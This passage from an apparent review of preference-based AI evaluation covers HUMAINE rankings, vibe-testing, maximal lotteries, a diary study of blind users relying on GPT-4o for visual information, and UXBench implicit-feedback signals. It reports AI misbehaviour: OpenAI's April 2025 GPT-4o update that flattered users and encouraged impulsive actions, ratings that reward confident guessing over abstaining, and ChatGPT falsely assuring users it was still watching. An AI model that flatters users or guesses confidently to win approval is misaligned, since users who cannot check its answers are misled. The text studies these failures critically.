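P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. It combines the difference in the models' general strength with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Each of the five questions has its own tie parameter ν, which is 0.22 if two equal models tie 10% of the time and 3.7 if they tie 65% of the time.

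The last step reweights the group adjustments to match the census. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 for people aged 18 to 34, zero for the middle group and −0.3 for people aged 55 and over, and that these groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population. The weighted adjustment is −0.036, which HUMAINE's scaling factor of 1/√3 reduces to −0.02. Against an otherwise equal opponent, and leaving out ties, the model would win 59% of the youngest group's votes and 41% of the oldest group's. The census-weighted figure is 49%, which doesn't describe either group well.

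### How much do the groups disagree?

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. When Petrova and colleagues compared this ranking with HELM, a collection of capability benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13th on HELM.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants.

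Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in votes could move a model several places. But chance should affect the rankings by age, ethnicity and politics about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts for age were about twice as large.

Age itself may not be the cause, though. Participants chose their own topics, and health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations. If older people asked about health more often, their votes would partly reflect which models are good at health questions. Experience with chatbots could also differ by age, and HUMAINE didn't adjust for it.

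The rankings also differed by question. Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for both communication style and adaptiveness. But participants may not separate these qualities very well. In a pilot, 514 people rated models on 30 aspects, and many of the ratings were so closely related that the researchers reduced the aspects to four.

Participants called a tie in 65% of their judgements on trust and safety, compared with 10% of their judgements on the overall winner. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, which may have given the models little chance to do something unsafe. A tie could mean that both models seemed trustworthy, that neither did, or that the participant couldn't tell. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing these qualities with specific scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

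The authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants and supplied the participants for HUMAINE. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes both the ranking and the participant pool to AI labs. Prolific therefore benefits if people conclude that unrecruited voters are unreliable, although it has no obvious interest in which model wins. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. Census weights can't make Prolific's older participants typical of older people in general, many of whom would never sign up for paid online studies.

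### Does one person's ranking match the average?

People of the same age can also want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 frequent users of the site then called Chatbot Arena. The average correlation (Spearman's rho) between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

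Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but the figure of 0.04 is not good evidence for that. It comes from the same votes as the Elo correlation, which would also be near zero if users' tastes were unrelated to the average. A more likely explanation is that separate Bradley–Terry scores for 20 models are very unstable with so few votes.

Even 0.43 may mostly reflect noise. Users submitted an average of 59 different prompts, so each model appeared in about six of a typical user's battles. A win rate from six battles has a standard error of about 0.2. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 0.15, a user with perfectly average tastes would still show a correlation of only about

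0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.6

The spread of 0.15 is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a low personal correlation doesn't have to mean unusual tastes.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating how widely tastes vary across the population rather than ranking models for individual users. The researchers used 115,396 English-language votes from Arena. An AI judge scored the accuracy of each reply, and the researchers measured features such as length, tables and emoji.

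Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but an estimated 16% of users gave it no weight. Some of those users may instead have disagreed with the AI judge about accuracy. The average user slightly preferred replies with a table, while 42% preferred replies without one. Only 9% preferred shorter replies.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with these tastes and gave them ten models to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite. Gemini was usually not a bad choice even for them, because when each user got their own favourite for every prompt, that favourite beat Gemini only 55% of the time.

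Choosing the best of ten models' replies for each user and prompt raised the win rate to 65%. Much of this gain came from having ten replies to choose from, since the best of ten replies from Gemini alone won 61% of the time. The models chosen in the ten-model test averaged 63 on an index of capability benchmarks, compared with 70 for Gemini. The replies that best suited users' tastes therefore often came from models with lower benchmark scores.

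These win rates are predictions, not results from new votes. The method also can't fully separate differences between people from day-to-day changes in what one person wants, so it may overstate how much people disagree.

### Vibe-testing

Many people deal with these differences by trying a model on their own work, an informal practice known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about it in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of those surveyed, 82% had done it and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

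The 86% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary users. The respondents were volunteers from social media, 94% of them had a technical background, and they could answer yes if even one model had ever surprised them. Their criteria were fairly conventional, with 92% looking at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well a reply fitted their work.

Itzhak and colleagues also analysed 40 public comparisons of models, mostly on YouTube and Reddit. They concluded that vibe-testers personalise both the prompts they try and the criteria they use to judge the replies. The researchers then automated both parts for coding tasks:

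1. Write a short description of a user, such as a student with limited Python experience. An AI model turns it into a profile of preferences.
2. Rewrite a benchmark question as that user might ask it. One question asked for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also asked for readable code, explanations for someone who knew only basic Python, and small experiments to try. The advanced developer's version wanted the code and a very brief note.
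3. Give the new prompt to two models and run the benchmark's tests on their code. If only one model passes, it wins.
4. Otherwise, AI judges compare the replies from that user's point of view on seven qualities, including clarity and tone. They see each pair in both orders.

The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. The neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

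| User profile | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for every profile, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor. The judges predicted that a beginner would prefer GPT-OSS-20B's fuller explanations.

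Once the beginner asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 provided them and usually won. The four profiles were also much closer together with personalised prompts than with the original ones. Some of the disagreement on benchmark prompts may therefore disappear when users say what they want. Similarly, when Fradkin and colleagues described a simulated user's tastes in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time, although users' estimated taste for links explained much of the gain.

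The 77% figure is doubtful. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the AI judges' decisions. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on replies to the original prompts but only 40% on replies to personalised ones, which is no better than chance. Their agreement with the AI judges fell from 89% to 50%. The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and the students said they sometimes skimmed the long replies. They were also judging on behalf of imaginary users whose needs they didn't always share.

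The students judged GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B. They never compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no person has checked the change from 3% to 77%.

GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalised prompts, and both it and GPT-OSS-20B were among the three judges. With both excluded as judges, GPT-5.1's result for the beginner was similar, rising from 7% to 72%. But when Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's result rose only from 4% to 40%. GPT-5.1 improved a lot in both checks, but it isn't clear that a beginner would prefer it.

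In a better test, real beginners would bring their own questions and judge the replies themselves. The same approach should work for images, where one person might want a one-sentence description of a photo and another might want every detail.

### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes no ranking can represent the majority's choices. Suppose three groups of users compare three models that describe photos:

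| Group | Share of users | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | C, A, B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by 65% to 35%. B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

When each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate (55%), even though almost two-thirds of users prefer A to B.

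A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. It treats the choice as a game in which one player picks a model at random and an opponent tries to pick something users like better. For each pair, M is the share of votes won minus the share lost, and p and q are the two players' probabilities. The lottery is the p that gives

max over p of ( min over q of pᵀMq )

In a cycle of three, each model's probability in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 50 points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 30, so the lottery is A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Against A, a model drawn from this lottery wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% of the time. It also wins 50% of the time against B and against C, so no model has an advantage over it.

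Economists worked out this method decades ago. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models and cautioned that the result can depend heavily on the mix of voters. If the groups in the example were 49%, 30% and 21% of users, A's probability would be 58%. If they were instead 51%, 29% and 20%, A would beat both other models and its probability would rise to 100%, even though nearly half of users prefer C to A.

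Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the win rate in the group where it does worst. On votes from LMArena, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the researchers split the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt, the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries did better than ordinary ones in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones. The same happened when they split HUMAINE's votes by ethnicity.

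The pooled LMArena votes had a single winner, so there was no cycle at the top. The practical problem was disagreement between groups. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. For instance, non-English groups liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than a version of Claude Opus 4 that was stronger overall. Because these pairs were chosen for their disagreement, chance probably exaggerates it somewhat.

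Lotteries have another advantage over Bradley–Terry rankings, which can change when a company adds near-copies of a model. A lottery divides the original model's probability among exact copies. But a random draw isn't much use to someone choosing one assistant, who would do better to treat the models in the lottery as a shortlist. A service that knows a prompt is in Polish can skip the lottery and use the model that Polish speakers like best.

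### Language, accent and culture in speech and images

When people speak to a model, groups with the same tastes may still disagree about it because some voices are harder for it to understand, so the groups get answers of different quality. Typed words reach the model unchanged, whoever types them.

Voice Showdown has the most direct evidence. Gosai and colleagues found that GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio tied for first place among models that reply in speech, but GPT-4o Audio led in most languages other than English. Since most comparisons were in English, the overall ranking mostly reflected English speakers' experience. GPT Realtime 1.5 won fewer than half of its comparisons in every language other than English. One user complained that the model had mistaken their speech for incoherence and recommended mental health support, while Qwen 3 Omni recognised a Nigerian language.

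When the models replied in writing, however, the two Gemini 3 models led in every language, so the average ranking would have been a good guide to the top models.

These voters are self-selected too. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*, they get free access to leading models in exchange for occasional votes, which may attract people who want to try several models without paying. Scale AI also has a text ranking, which it breaks down by demographics, region and profession. Similar breakdowns for speech would help separate the effect of language from that of age.

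Other studies of speech models measure accuracy, not users' opinions. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested recognised speech and answered spoken questions about equally well across demographic groups, though one, DeSTA2.5, did noticeably worse with accented speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), however, found that real accents and background noise caused recognition errors that tests with clean recordings had missed. For Chinese speech, *RealTalk-CN* (2025) found that the effects of age and regional accent depended on the model, and that Qwen models performed consistently across age groups. A buyer can't assume that a model that works well for one group of speakers will work well for another.

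Listeners may also react differently to the model's own voice. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), crowdworkers rated synthetic voices with American, British, African, Australian and Indian accents. Accent made no significant difference to the ratings, but low-pitched voices scored 0.31 points lower. The analysis included only voices whose accent the listeners had identified correctly, so it may have left out the worst imitations. The crowdworkers also rated short recordings rather than conversations with an assistant.

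There is even less evidence on images. Garg and colleagues' results on flawed photos suggest that an average over sighted users' photos would overstate how well a model serves blind people. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares AI judges with people from matching cultural backgrounds, using 626 pairs of generated images of American and Chinese concepts. It had only ten human raters, all aged 24 to 30, so it can't show whether older people in either culture would see the images differently.

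## Can users be satisfied with wrong answers?

Users can be satisfied with wrong answers if they can't tell that the answers are wrong. The best evidence for multimodal models comes from blind and low-vision people, who use them to read labels, find objects and describe rooms, and who often have no quick way to check a reply. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 of these users kept a diary for two weeks. They were mostly satisfied, although more than a fifth of the questions that their photos could answer got a reply containing false information.

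### The VisionPal diary study

The participants were 19 to 75 years old. Thirteen were blind, seven had low vision, and all had used similar apps before. Between October and December 2024 they used VisionPal, an iPhone app that the researchers built to resemble popular ones such as Be My AI. Each use had up to three steps:

1. The participant took a photo, and GPT-4o described it in one sentence.
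2. The participant could ask questions about the photo in a chat, and did so 68% of the time.
3. The participant rated satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5 and wrote down what they had wanted to know.

This produced 551 diary entries, 446 of them with ratings. The researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app's replies.

Three researchers then compared the app's output with the photos. A description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations (details with no visible basis in the photo), 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had more. For the chats, they first decided whether the photo contained enough evidence to answer each question. It did for 549 of the 626 questions, and the table shows the results for those.

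| Reply | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Refusal | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

In total, 122 replies (22.2%) contained something false. The share rises to 26% if only the questions that the app tried to answer count.

The one-sentence descriptions were much better, averaging 2.91 out of 3. This is probably because the model could choose what to describe, while a question could be about any detail in the photo, including the small print.

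Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5 and average trust was 3.76. Only 31 of the 446 rated entries had a satisfaction rating of 1 or 2.

Reading text was the most common request, and 34.6% of the replies to those requests contained false information. Some errors were dangerous. The app got medicine doses wrong, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, and gave wrong cooking times and temperatures. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, the app said no, but a friend who was there could see the mould.

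The app's refusals did little to prevent such errors, because they were mostly about privacy. It refused to read the details on one participant's envelope but read out another's letter about salary payments. When text was illegible, it still gave confident-sounding answers.

The averages alone don't prove that people were satisfied with wrong answers, because most entries contained nothing false. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report separate ratings for entries with right and wrong answers, so satisfaction with wrong answers can only be roughly estimated. Conversations had about 1.7 questions each, so the 122 false replies probably affected at least 70 conversations. About a fifth of all entries had no rating, which leaves nearly 60 rated conversations with a false reply. Even if all 31 low ratings came from these conversations, about half would have been rated neutral or good. The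 true share is probably higher, because some low ratings were for other problems, such as having to ask too many questions.

### The earlier study of a captioning model

The same group had run a similar study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), with Microsoft's image description service, which used an older kind of model that could only write captions.

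| | Captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
| Could answer questions | No | Yes |
| Could read text | No | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 2.76 of 5 | 4.13 of 5 |
| Trust | 2.43 of 4 | 3.76 of 5 |
| Description accuracy | 1.95 of 3 | 2.91 of 3 |

The later trust rating converts to 3.07 on a four-point scale, so trust rose as well as satisfaction. This is good evidence that people found the newer app much more useful. However, the two studies had different participants, and the newer app had more features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better image recognition.

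The accuracy scores aren't directly comparable either. Researchers in the earlier study judged how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so leaving out something important could lower the score. Those in the later study counted only false details. The difference matters because people also draw conclusions from what a description omits. One participant in the earlier study wanted to sit in a chapel alone, and concluded it was empty because the description mentioned no people. She was right, but if the model had missed someone, the later scoring method could still have given the description a 3.

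Higher satisfaction also doesn't mean that the newer app was safer. It could read medicine labels, which the captioning app couldn't, so there was a new risk of misreading them. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report on the GPT-4o study, suggests that greater trust and satisfaction led people to use the app in high-stakes situations. One participant asked it how much Tylenol to take. Trust may have played a part, but people may also have asked about medicines because the app could now read the packaging.

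Accuracy had a statistically significant effect on satisfaction in the earlier study, but there were sensible exceptions. One participant photographed a church pew to find out what was on it, and the app described a wood cabinet with a white device. She worked out that the "device" was probably paper, and that it must be the sermon notes. The description was wrong, but it helped her learn what she needed to know, and she rated her satisfaction with it 4 out of 5.

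### Why people miss errors

Participants usually noticed an error when they acted on the answer or when a sighted person corrected it. One rated their satisfaction 1 after the app misread an aeroplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding. Another caught the model inventing braille labels on ink cartridges. A person can check for braille by touch, but a wrong dose is harder to notice because it sounds as plausible as the right one.

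Blind users may not blame the model even when something seems wrong. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes a "self-blame bias", in which people attribute errors to their own camera angle or lighting, and links this to the difficulty of telling a bad photo from a bad prediction without seeing the image.

Sighted people have the same problem with facts that aren't visible. Someone who photographs a mushroom can check the model's description of its colour, but may not know whether the species name is right.

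Fluent answers make errors harder to notice. In a 2024 experiment described in the preliminary report, Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind and low-vision people to judge answers to questions about photos. Participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct.

A confident tone can have a similar effect, even on people who can look up the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with five text models that wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instruction, marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error,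 excluding refusals.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, but the crowdworkers, who had been asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, found the fewest there.

The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive responses is too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The experiment involved no images, but people would probably be no better at finding errors in answers about a photo they can't see.

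A separate group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although good responses may simply sound more confident. In a related test, refusals lowered the quality ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

Ratings like these can reward a model for guessing. Suppose users give 5 to a reply that seems fine, 3 to a refusal and 1 to an error they notice. If w is the share of replies that are wrong, r the share that are refusals and d the share of errors that users notice, the average rating is

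5 − 4dw − 2r

If users notice one error in five, a careful model that is wrong 10% of the time and refuses 20% of the time would score 4.52, while a guessing model that is wrong 26% of the time and never refuses would score 4.79. The careful model would score higher only if users noticed more than 62.5% of errors. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked only 57% as many errors as the researchers did, even in the cautious responses.

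### Newer models and live video

VisionPal used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and today's models probably misread fewer labels. But they may still answer when they should abstain, which *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests in vision-language models. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting abstained in 3.9% of the cases where it should have in one set of results, and 19.3% in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting ranged from 6.7% to 62.7%. These two models aren't the latest either, and rates on this benchmark may differ from those in everyday use.

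Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that helping someone with a task takes more than describing a photo well. They propose nine behaviours that make up a "visual assistant" skill:

- State facts neutrally, without telling the user how to feel about them.
- Agree with the user on how much detail to give and how to communicate.
- Find out the user's goal and stick to it.
- Explain how to take a better photo.
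- Give a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out uncertain information.
- Adapt to the user's abilities and situation.
- Warn the user about private information in the photo.
- Say how certain the answer is.
- Refer the user to a person or a manual when necessary.

The list comes from participants' experiences and earlier research, and the researchers haven't tested whether a model that follows it makes fewer errors. Stating uncertainty and asking for a better photo seem most likely to help with errors that users can't detect. Giving a best guess with a caveat would reduce needless refusals, but could mislead anyone who ignores the caveat.

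One small study suggests that a model can express uncertainty without losing users' trust. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sighted by Default*, built a live-video assistant that states what it is confident about, flags important details it is unsure of and leaves out the rest. Nine blind and low-vision people used it to find their way and locate objects. They succeeded about as often as with Doubao, a commercial assistant, but averaged 91.7 seconds rather than 116.7 and trusted the new assistant more. Its replies were also shorter and more focused on the task, so how it handles uncertainty may not be the main reason for the higher trust.

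Live video can also expose errors sooner, because people act on the answers immediately. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* studied eight people using ChatGPT's live video mode. Most of them asked ChatGPT whether it could keep describing what the camera saw, and it assured them it could. One of them then moved the camera around, heard nothing and concluded that it was lying. ChatGPT also told a participant that there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't one. The app warned against using it for navigation or for health and safety decisions, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it.

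### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. The update changed ChatGPT's general conversational behavior and came after the VisionPal study, so it doesn't explain the errors in that study.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automatic tests generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company chose to trust the positive signals from users, which it later called a mistake.

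The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The cause seems to have been a combination of changes to training. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish figures showing how much each change contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

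OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. It also promised to block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in training.

User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored after the release. The company doesn't explain why the full release exposed within days what the A/B test had missed. Perhaps like and dislike totals showed that people were pleased, while written complaints described what the model was doing.

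### Are users the best judges of their own needs?

For tone, effort and fit, users' own judgement is generally a better guide to their needs than any researcher or answer key. One VisionPal participant found it manipulative when the app called a scene a "warm setting", and complained that getting all the information out of it was "like pulling teeth". Another, a potter, wanted to hear how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person, and asked about them part by part. Only these participants could say whether the replies suited them. The people whose own post the app refused to read also knew better what they needed than the developers who had set its limits.

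Users can be careful about facts too. Participants in the captioning study tested the app on familiar rooms and objects to learn how far to trust it. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision people still keep high-stakes tasks for a human they trust. But people don't always follow such rules. VisionPal's users asked about medicines, and one gradually stopped checking its answers after many had turned out to be right. A short run of correct answers is weak evidence of reliability. If one label reading in 20 is wrong, someone who checks the first ten has a 60% chance of finding no errors.

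Users' judgement is least reliable when they can't check a fact or when the harm comes later. VisionPal's users rated each answer soon after getting it, before a wrong dose could have had any effect. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job on impulse, they may be very happy with the conversation that evening. Asking again after a month would catch some of these cases, but only if the person connects the harm with the reply. Someone who takes half the right dose and stays ill may never suspect that the model misread the label. Users can say whether a reply was clear and worth the effort, but someone has to compare the dose with the label, as the researchers did in the diary study.

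## Can satisfaction be read from user behaviour?

User behaviour can show which of two models people are happier with, as long as many people use each model and the company assigns people to models at random. It shows much less reliably whether one person was satisfied with one reply, because the same action can mean opposite things. Nearly all the evidence comes from text assistants.

### The signals in UXBench

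Most users never press a feedback button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. At that rate, if a new model cut dislikes by a fifth, a company would need about 220,000 sessions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

The researchers, from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, therefore also looked for implicit feedback. They studied what users did around the time they pressed "dislike", wrote rules for five other signals, and had a language model check the matches. The last column of the table lists some ways each signal could mislead.

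| Signal | Count | What the user does | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 10,337 | Sends almost the same message again | The user wants a second joke |
| Rephrase | 4,773 | Rewords the request | The first reply helped the user see what to ask |
| Skim | 756 | Replies too soon to have read the answer | The first line was all the user needed |
| Complain | 199 | Says something is wrong | The user is acting out an argument in a role-play |
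| Dismiss | 187 | Brushes the reply off | The user has just solved the problem another way |
| Dislike | 65 | Presses the button | The model rightly refused a request |

The rule for skimming uses the time t in seconds until the user's next message and the length L of the reply in characters. It flags a reply when

t / L < 0.15 and t < 30

The first condition corresponds to reading faster than 400 characters a minute, which sets a limit of 15 seconds for a 100-character reply. Above 200 characters, the 30-second limit applies instead. Replies in the benchmark average about 800 characters, so the rule mostly flags people who answer within half a minute. It would count someone as dissatisfied for noticing nuts in a recipe and typing "no nuts" after 20 seconds, but would miss someone who gives up and leaves.

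Meta builds models for social chat with AI characters, and one signal it treats as positive is the user continuing within ten minutes (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). A message sent after 20 seconds could therefore be a bad sign at Tencent and a good one at Meta. Both interpretations could be right, since people chat with a character for company rather than to get an answer and leave.

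*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 coding conversations from older public chat logs and found that satisfaction fell as conversations got longer and turned to fixing errors.

Users' messages can be ambiguous too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) infers developers' satisfaction from their next prompt. Developers count as satisfied if they say thanks or move smoothly to the next step, while an error message pasted without comment counts as "cannot judge". If the AI then apologises, the apology counts as evidence of dissatisfaction. By this rule, a model that apologises for no reason would look worse than it is.

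*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) looks for dissatisfaction that Japanese users don't put into words. Its simplest prompt gives GPT-5.1 a single message and instructs it to flag the user if they might be dissatisfied. This could catch unstated frustration, but the wording "might be" also encourages false alarms. A single message also can't show whether "again" is a complaint or a request for more.

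### Can a model recognise a disliked reply?

UXBench has 7,400 test cases in three tasks. In the first, a model reads 1,000 replies that received positive user feedback and 1,000 that received negative feedback, along with the earlier conversation, and judges whether the user was satisfied. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Model | Overall | Good replies | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
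| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's trained model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy of the 26 general models, and GPT-5.2 recognised the most bad replies. All 26 rated replies too favourably. Hong and colleagues then trained a model on about 17,000 replies with explicit feedback, and it recognised more of the bad replies than any general model did.

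It also recognised fewer of the good replies. Its overall lead over Opus is 1.9 points, which could be chance with 2,000 cases. Much of the improvement on bad replies therefore seems to come from labelling more replies bad overall. That may still suit a company looking for failures.

People also found the task difficult. Three raters with call-centre experience judged 50 cases each and got 66% to 74% right. The text of a conversation apparently shows only part of what the user felt.

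Half of the test cases are bad, a much larger share than in ordinary use. In 100,000 sessions with 160 dislikes, the trained model would find about 116 of the disliked sessions. If it misjudged all other sessions as often as it misjudged good replies in the test, it would also flag nearly 17,900 sessions without a dislike. Some of these users may have been unhappy without pressing dislike, but their number can't be worked out from the dislikes.

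In UXBench, the most common fault in the bad replies was verbosity, at 34%, followed by incomplete work at 25%. Factual errors accounted for 11%. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the faults, with human checks, so the percentages don't come from users' own explanations. The verbosity result is surprising because voters in VisionArena tended to choose the longer reply. A long answer may look thorough beside a short one but be tiresome to read on its own. The two sets of users also asked for different things.

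### Do newer models give better replies?

In UXBench's second task, models answer 4,900 requests whose original replies drew explicit negative feedback. The trained model rated 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's new replies as good, the highest share, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30.8% for GPT-5.2.

Across 16 models, release date correlated with the share of good replies (Spearman's rho 0.52, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.85). Newer models probably do better, but the correlation could be anywhere from near zero to strong. Without the lightweight models, rho was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant. Release date is only a rough stand-in for capability, so this doesn't directly test whether benchmark scores predict experience.

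The third task has 500 conversations in which the user has just complained. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 12.8% of its replies counted as good. Models mostly apologised (46% of replies) or agreed with the user (29%), and went straight to a correction in under 4%.

These very low scores may partly reflect the scoring method. The trained model takes both the complaint and the new reply as input, so it may predict an unhappy user almost regardless of the reply. Hong and colleagues also report that in more than 83% of 2,000 sampled complaints, the user left after the next reply. They attribute this to poor replies, but a user who finally gets the right answer also has a reason to leave.

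Hong and colleagues used a trained model for scoring because ordinary AI judges disagreed sharply and often favoured models from their own family. On 500 requests, GPT-5.2 chose GPT-5.1's reply over Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing the same two models, chose its own reply 83.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception and chose its own reply over Gemini's only 24.4% of the time.

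Tencent's scoring model may have its own biases. It is based on Tencent's Hunyuan 3 and learned from feedback on Tencent's assistant. It does not obviously favour Hunyuan, since Hunyuan 3 Preview came only tenth on the second task. However, the scores reflect the tastes of one product's users who volunteered their logs and pressed a feedback button, and other people may have different tastes. The researchers also ran the model on three English benchmarks and got broadly similar rankings, but because the same model did the scoring, this is weak evidence of English speakers' satisfaction.

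In a small human check, five raters compared 30 pairs of replies in each of three settings. When the scoring model had labelled one reply good and the other bad, the raters preferred the one labelled good 83.3% of the time. With 30 pairs, the true figure could be between about 66% and 93%. The raters also weren't the users who had made the requests.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026 to rank models on longer work, such as building a website or analysing files. Each session gets one model at random, and the user never learns which. The original method, as Arena (2026) describes it, used five signals:

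- Confirmed success is the user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" on a task.
- Praise versus complaint compares how often the user's messages praise and criticise the work.
- Steerability is whether the model fixes a mistake after the user corrects it.
- Bash recovery is how many more commands the model needs after one fails through its own fault.
- Tool hallucination is whether the model calls a tool that doesn't exist.

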